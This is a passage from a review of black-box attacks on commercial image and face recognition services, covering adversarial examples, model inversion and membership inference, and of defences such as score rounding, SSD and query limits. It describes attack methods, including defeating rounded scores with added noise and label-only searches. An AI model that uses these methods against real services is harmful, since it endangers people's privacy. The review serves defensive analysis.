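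An earlier version of the paper, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), called this the first targeted attack on a commercially deployed system. The 2018 version claims only that it was the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision. It also describes an experiment in which Yanpei Liu and others made targeted pictures using their own networks and tried them on Clarifai, where 18% worked.

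### Ignoring Clarifai's scores

At about the same time, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the label a service returns. It also starts from an image that already gets a different label from the image being attacked. This can be random noise for an untargeted attack, and is a picture of the target class for a targeted one.

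The attack then follows the boundary between right and wrong names towards the original photograph. At each step, the attacker changes the picture at random while keeping it the same distance from the original. If the service still misnames the picture, the attacker tries a small move closer. The attacker discards any change that restores the correct name. In one laboratory example, the picture clearly showed a cat after about 10,000 queries, but the network still classified it as a Dalmatian.

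Brendel and colleagues tried the untargeted version on two Clarifai models, one that recognised more than 500 brands and one that recognised more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned scores with the names, but the researchers withheld the scores from the attack. They counted an attempt as successful if the service named a different brand or celebrity, or none at all.

Brendel and colleagues show five successful pictures for each model. Most had a mean squared difference from the original of 0.001 to 0.01. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this is a typical change of about 3% to 10% per pixel, which left slightly noticeable noise in some pictures. For a few, such as the Shell and SAP logos, the difference was about 0.0000001, as small as on the laboratory networks. Overall, they found Clarifai's models harder to fool.

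The test confirms that an attacker can fool a recognition service without using its scores. It doesn't establish how reliably the attack works or how many queries it needs, because the researchers selected the photographs themselves and report no success rate or query count for Clarifai. On ResNet-50, a standard laboratory network, the attack took about 1.2 million queries to reach its smallest change, although far fewer were enough for a change that people would barely see.

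### When a label beats a label and a score

The comparison by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that a single score helps an attacker a great deal. Suya and colleagues treated top-k outputs as a separate setting and compared newer attacks, but their result was less clear.

Square Attack, a strong random-search method for full score vectors, can be adapted to start from a picture of the target class. In targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries and only the top score visible, the adapted version did much better than the attack by Ilyas and colleagues as the number of queries grew. But SignFlip, which uses only labels, beat it over most of the query range.

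Extra information can't make the best possible attack worse, since an attacker can always ignore it. The result therefore reflects how little work researchers had done on top-k attacks. The 54-fold difference between one score and none in the 2018 test also partly reflects the methods of the time, so the true value of that one score is unknown.

Attacks with full score vectors still had a large advantage, almost always succeeding with 10,000 queries, while the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time. Suya and colleagues report a success rate of over 30% for their adapted top-k attack, apparently with the same number of queries. If so, it led SignFlip at first and fell behind later. They expect combining the two approaches to work better, but their first attempts showed that this was not straightforward.

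*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) cites Ilyas and colleagues for the view that attacks that use scores are generally stronger than attacks that use only labels. The review supports this for full score vectors, but not for the top-1 attacks available in 2023.

### Twenty-one queries for any wrong name

Untargeted attacks have since become very cheap. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, tested a label-only attack on Google Cloud Vision and three other commercial services. Changing each pixel by at most 0.05, the attack fooled Google on every picture with a median of 21 queries, which would cost about five cents at $2.40 per 1,000 queries. An earlier label-only attack succeeded on 53% of pictures, with a median of 26 queries. On the other three services, the new attack's success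 rate ranged from 75% to 100%.

Much of the saving in queries comes from starting with a better noise pattern. Without querying the service, the attacker chooses a pattern with the mix of coarse and fine detail to which image classifiers tend to be most sensitive. The attacker then reverses parts of the pattern, swapping brighter pixels for darker ones and vice versa, and keeps the changes that let a fainter pattern fool the service.

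An attacker with local models may need even fewer queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes an attack that used 20 local models to prepare its pictures. It changed Google's top label for 91 of 100 photographs, with an average of 2.9 queries. Any change of the top label counted as a success, so some successes may have been trivial. In Google's own example, a picture of a dog also scores 0.86 for "vertebrate", and a swap between "dog" and "vertebrate" would hardly mislead anyone.

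*GreedyPixel* (2025) uses the scores and changes only a few pixels. With at most 400 queries to Google Cloud Vision or Amazon Rekognition, it lowered the correct class's score, sometimes to zero. A zero may mean only that the label dropped off the list, since Amazon omits labels scoring below 55% by default.

Targeted attacks remain harder. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) attacked laboratory classifiers using only labels and one picture of the target class. With 5,000 queries, and changing each pixel by at most 0.03, they succeeded on 81.0% of pictures when the classifier had ten classes, but only 30.4% when it had 100. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes they reached 40.2% with a looser limit of 0.2 per pixel, and using thirty pictures of the target class instead of one raised this to 77.4%. These attacks used far fewer queries than the 2.7 million in the 2018 label-only test, but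 the ImageNet results are not directly comparable with that test because their pixel limit was four times as loose.

Other attackers create the picture on a local substitute network and then submit it, so they need neither the service's scores nor a picture of the target class. The picture may not fool the service, however, because two networks may rely on different parts of an image to recognize the same object. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) therefore planted signs of the target throughout the picture. This raised a standard method's average success rate on other laboratory networks from 38.6% to 49.7% with one substitute, but only from 2.1% to 8.4% with another. It also improved results on Google Cloud Vision.

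### The picture an inverter lacks

Inversion attacks also search using only the target's score, or using noisy copies when the service returns no scores. Photographs of dogs are easy to find, but an inversion attack can't start from a picture of the target person because that is what the attacker is trying to obtain.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much such a picture helps. They determined whether each pixel value in a photograph would have to rise or fall to approach a reference picture, then changed all the values in those directions by increasing amounts. On ImageNet, this produced the target label for 10.1% of references from the target class, but only 0.5% of references from other classes. The rate for references from other classes was 3.6% with 100 classes and 21.5% with ten. An attacker without a picture of the target therefore has much more difficulty getting started when the model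 has many classes.

The altered picture of skiers scored 91% for "dog" without looking like one, which is what an attacker trying to fool the service wants. The same picture would be a failure for an attacker trying to find out what the target looks like. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers evolved images of noise and abstract patterns that a classifier assigned to particular classes, although people could not recognise anything in them. Searching among generated faces, as MIRROR does, makes an unrecognisable result less likely.

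However, inversion could help someone fool a service. Suya and colleagues suggest using it to obtain pictures that represent the model's classes. An attacker could then start a targeted attack from a rebuilt face that the service accepts as the target, even if it is a poor likeness. They did not test the idea, and they warn that the preparation could take millions of queries.

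## Shortening, rounding and disturbing scores as defences

Recognition services mostly shorten their score lists for convenience, but researchers have also tested shortening, rounding and deliberately altering scores as defences. How well these work depends heavily on the attack. A change that defeats an attack relying on tiny score differences may do nothing against one that relies on changes in the predicted label.

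### Rounding the scores

In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues tested whether rounding would stop an attacker who lacked the model's parameters from rebuilding faces pixel by pixel. They used the softmax regression classifier for 40 people and rounded the target's score to the nearest 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. At 0.05 the attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and at 0.1 it produced no image at all.

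Rounding hides the small improvements in score that guide such a search, and the search is hardest at the start. A blank image probably gives each of the 40 people a score near 1/40, or 0.025, which rounds to zero at the nearest 0.1. Changing a single pixel is unlikely to raise that score enough to change the rounded value.

Fredrikson and colleagues called their test preliminary and had not tried to adapt the attack to rounded scores, although a way to do so had been published more than ten years earlier. In 2001, the BioAPI Consortium, which published a specification for biometric software, recommended rounding match scores to stop this kind of step-by-step search. *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data* (Adler, 2004) showed that an attacker could get around the rounding by deliberately degrading the image.

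If a service truncates scores to one decimal place, an attacker cannot see an improvement from 0.63 to 0.64 because both appear as 0.6. To detect such improvements, the attacker adds noise to one quarter of the face until the displayed score drops to 0.5, which puts the true score just below 0.6. A small improvement in the opposite quarter then raises the displayed score back to 0.6. The attacker keeps the improvement, removes the noise and repeats the process elsewhere.

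Adler attacked a commercial face recognition program, using pictures of five people and rounding the match scores at three levels. The search adjusted eigenfaces, as DarkerBB later did, and each run took 135,000 comparisons. Adler converted the scores into the probability that two pictures show the same person. For a typical target, this probability rose from 22.9% to 99.8% with almost no rounding and to 97.8% with the coarsest rounding. It ended above 95% for every rebuilt face.

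The coarsest rounding still gave some protection. It slowed the search, and the resulting face would not have passed a system set to accept only 1% of impostors. Adler expected a longer search with more eigenfaces to do better. The test measured whether the program under attack accepted the faces, so it doesn't show that a person would have recognised them.

Newer searches may also cope better with rounding than the 2015 attack did. MIRROR compares whole faces, whose scores can differ by far more than changing one pixel would alter a score. But if every early candidate's score rounds to zero, MIRROR has the same problem as when the target is missing from the list. An and colleagues tested three ways of training the model as defences, but they did not test rounding, so they give no figure for its effect on MIRROR.

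Rounding scores cannot stop label-only attacks, because it leaves the top label unchanged. Boundary repulsion, for example, would work equally well whether or not the service rounded its scores.

*Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) describes an attack on a login system that answers only yes or no. The attack recovers the stored face template from those answers and turns it into a picture that passes the system more than 98% of the time. However, the attacker must be able to submit enough templates of their own, which a service that accepts only photographs would not directly allow.

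### Who was in the training data

Researchers have measured the effect of k more systematically for membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attack doesn't reconstruct the record, but it can still reveal private information. If a model was trained only on cancer patients, for example, showing that a person's record was in the training data reveals that the person has cancer.

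The attack works because models tend to make more confident predictions on records they were trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, describes a very simple version, which treats a record as a training record if its highest score exceeds a threshold. This rule uses only the highest score, so shortening the list to that one score would not affect it.

Shokri and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, tested a more elaborate attack on two 100-class classifiers, one for shopping records and one for hospital stays. The table shows how often the attack correctly identified whether a record had been in the training data. Guessing would be right half the time.

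| What the model returned | Shopping records | Hospital stays |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 scores | 92% | 83% |
| The top three scores | 92% | 83% |
| The top score | 89% | 82% |
| The label only | 66% | 73% |
| All scores, rounded to one decimal place | 89% | 81% |

Withholding 97 of the 100 scores did not change the attack's accuracy, and withholding 99 reduced it by at most three percentage points. Only withholding all 100 had a large effect.

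Shokri and colleagues also flattened the scores by dividing every raw number by a constant before the softmax. A constant of 5 would lower the top score in the five-person example from 0.60 to 0.27 without changing the order of the five people. The attack on the shopping classifier was still 88% accurate with a constant of 5 and 84% with a constant of 20.

### What a label still gives away

The low label-only figures turned out to reflect a weak attack. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, describe the simplest use of a label, which is to assume that any record the model gets wrong was not in its training data. If half the records under test were in the training data, the accuracy of this rule is:

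½ + (accuracy on training records − accuracy on new records) / 2

The shopping classifier labelled 66% of new records correctly, and the hospital classifier 55%. If both were right about nearly all their training records, the rule would be about 67% accurate for shopping and 73% for hospital stays. These figures are almost exactly the label-only results in the table, so Shokri and colleagues' attack may have got little more from the labels than the rule would.

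Choquette-Choo and colleagues learned much more about which records were in the training data by sending altered copies of each record. They rotated or shifted pictures, added random noise, or looked for the smallest change that produced a different label. The larger the change needed to alter a record's label, the more likely it was to be a training record. Ye and Zhu later used this idea to estimate missing scores for model inversion.

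On image classifiers, the attack based on the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted label did at least as well as one that used the full score vector. On other data, including shopping records and hospital stays, an attack that added noise to the inputs came within four percentage points of the score-based attacks, using 10,000 queries.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues then tried their label-only attacks on MemGuard, a defence that adds noise to the scores but never changes the label. MemGuard protected against the older score-based attack but had almost no effect on the label-only ones. They call this kind of defence confidence masking, because it hides the evidence in the scores while the model still responds differently to its training records. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) reached the same conclusion with two other attacks, and found that training records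 lie further from the decision boundary than other records.

These experiments mostly used small training sets, which models easily memorise. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that all the attacks became weaker as the training set grew. A commercial model trained on millions of pictures might therefore leak much less than the table suggests, whether or not it returns scores.

Reducing memorisation helped more than hiding scores. Shokri and colleagues did this by penalising large parameters during training (L2 regularisation). On the shopping classifier, a moderate penalty cut the attack's accuracy from 92% to 77% and raised the classifier's own accuracy from 66% to 72%. A penalty ten times as large cut the attack's accuracy to 53%, close to guessing, and left the classifier at 63%. The hospital classifier lost more accuracy for similar protection, dropping from 55% to 35% when the attack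 was reduced to 52%.

### Altering the scores to stop inversion

*Stealthy Shield Defense* (Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SSD, which changes a classifier's scores after they are computed, without retraining the model. The researchers designed it to reduce what the scores reveal about an image beyond its class. They report that it resists inversion better than earlier defences and does less harm to the model's usefulness.

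Liu and Zhu's 2026 study covered face, palm-print and iris classifiers, but they tested SSD only on irises. The attackers did not adapt their methods to the defence. The table shows the share of 150 people for whom both the attacked classifier and an independent one recognised the rebuilt iris. The compressed models store each number in about 4 bits instead of 32.

| Classifier | Attack | Success without SSD | Success with SSD | Classifier's accuracy |
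|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | Boundary repulsion (labels) | 66.0% | 65.3% | 95.2% → 94.0% |
| Uncompressed | Han and colleagues' search (scores) | 90.7% | 82.7% | 95.2% → 94.0% |
| Compressed to 4.5 bits | Boundary repulsion (labels) | 63.3% | 37.3% | 92.8% → 87.6% |
| Compressed to 4 bits | Boundary repulsion (labels) | 66.0% | 33.3% | 92.7% → 86.3% |

On the uncompressed classifier, SSD protected one person out of 150 from the label-only attack and 12 from the score-based one. The larger gains on the compressed models came with a drop in accuracy of five or six percentage points. On another 4-bit version, the score-based attack's success rate rose from 81.3% to 88.0% after the researchers added SSD.

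SSD's own rule helps explain the difference. It limits the total change to a score vector to a constant, ε, multiplied by the vector's entropy, which measures how evenly the scores are spread:

largest total change = ε × −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

With an ε of 0.1, SSD can change the five-person vector (0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2, 0.09) by 0.116 in total, enough to move about 0.06 from one person to another. It can change a vector with 0.99 for one person and 0.0025 for each of the others by only 0.007. A successful inversion search ends at faces or irises with very high scores, where SSD can alter the answer least.

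The compressed models in the table had been trained to be less certain, so SSD could change more of their labels. With the same ε of 0.1, it was expected to change 5% of them, compared with 0.26% for the uncompressed model. Changing labels disrupts a label-only attack, but it also gives honest users wrong answers.

A provider could also alter its answers to spoil the training data of an attacker's inversion network. This would work only if the network couldn't learn to handle the alteration, since Yang and colleagues' network learned to handle shortened lists by training on them.

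Fang and colleagues point out that changing the output protects only against attackers who have to use the API. Someone who obtains the model itself can read the original scores.

### Changing the model

Liu and Zhu used model compression as a defence. They stored each number in the palm-print classifier in 4 bits, then readjusted the rounding to recover accuracy without restoring too much of the separation between people. The score-based attack's success rate fell from 54% to 26%, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 96.6%. On irises, the same 4-bit compression reduced the attack's success rate only from 90.7% to 86.7%. Liu and Zhu chose among versions of each model by their accuracy on the test pictures, so the accuracy figures may be slightly too high.

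Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, proposed a defence known as MID. During training, it penalises the model for scores that carry more information about the image:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × (information the scores carry about the image)

A larger λ gives more privacy and usually less accuracy. MID reduced an older attack's success rate from 31% to 18%, but MIRROR's was 100% with or without MID. A different type of network recognised 74% of the faces rebuilt from the ordinary model and 73% of those rebuilt from the MID model.

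Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can affect the finished model. A common way to achieve it is to add noise to each training step. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that differentially private training and strong L2 regularisation were the only defences that meaningfully reduced membership inference, even for unusual records.

Training a face classifier with differential privacy did not stop the MIRROR attack. An and colleagues attacked such a classifier, and it accepted every rebuilt face as the target. Two other models ranked the target first for 70% and 100% of the faces. MIRROR does not report the strength of the privacy guarantee, and a stricter one might have given more protection. It also does not report whether the attacker had the model's parameters.

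Differential privacy can conceal whether one particular photograph was in the training data, but class reconstruction needs only what a person's photographs have in common. A classifier trained on 100 photographs of someone would still recognise them if it had been trained on 99.

### Making the attacker pay more

The strongest argument for hiding scores is that it makes attacks more expensive. An attacker who can see scores needs only one query to test whether a record was in the training data. At $0.001 a query, checking 1,000 people would cost $1. If the API returned only labels and each record took 10,000 queries, the same check would cost $10,000. That is enough to deter a merely curious attacker, and would make searching a large population very expensive.

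A provider that relies on attacks needing many queries can lose this protection when better attacks appear. *OSLO* (2024) notes that earlier label-only membership attacks typically need many queries and struggle to identify training records without also wrongly flagging many others. It proposes an attack that needs only one query per record.

For inversion, hiding scores works best together with a query limit. In Liu and Zhu's tests, the label-only search could use about 80,000 more queries per person than the score-based one. At the daily limit cited earlier for Clarifai, the extra queries would take 16 days. Without a limit, they would add only about $80, which an attacker seeking one valuable face might well pay.

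A query limit also gives a provider more time to notice unusual traffic. But an attacker can spread queries over several accounts, and a limit low enough to stop every attack would also block many customers. A login system that locks after a few dozen attempts can block even Kim and colleagues' attack, which uses 100 similarity scores, but a photo-sorting service can't sensibly set such a low limit.

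Azure restricts queries through customer accounts, and Google restricts who may query its celebrity gallery. These restrictions keep outsiders away however many scores the API returns. They don't protect against an insider or an approved customer, and an app that passes a service's scores on to its users exposes the gallery to outsiders again.

### What honest users lose

Returning fewer classes costs most customers little, but returning the name alone costs much more.

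Suppose an app labels a photograph automatically if the score is above 0.9, asks the user to confirm the label if the score is between 0.6 and 0.9, and otherwise leaves the photograph unlabelled. Rounding scores to the nearest 0.05 would affect only photographs with scores near those limits. Without scores, the app would have to treat doubtful and near-certain matches alike. Its developer could not send doubtful cases to a person for checking or notice when the model's confidence had fallen.

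Face verification depends even more on the score, because the right threshold varies with the use. Amazon, for example, recommends a stricter threshold for law enforcement. If the service returned only yes or no, the provider would have to choose the threshold or let customers set it in the request. A customer who can change the threshold and repeat the same comparison can also work out the hidden score. By halving the remaining range each time, they can find a whole-number score between 0 and 100 in seven queries. Adler notes that rounding has a similar drawback, because steps that are too wide make match scores harder for other software to interpret.

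Altered scores can mislead users who don't know about the alteration. After flattening, the 0.60 in the five-person example would appear as 0.27, and an app that required 0.5 would reject a match it used to accept. With SSD, some of the names are also wrong. On the iris classifier compressed to 4.5 bits, errors in 750 test pictures rose from 54 to 93.
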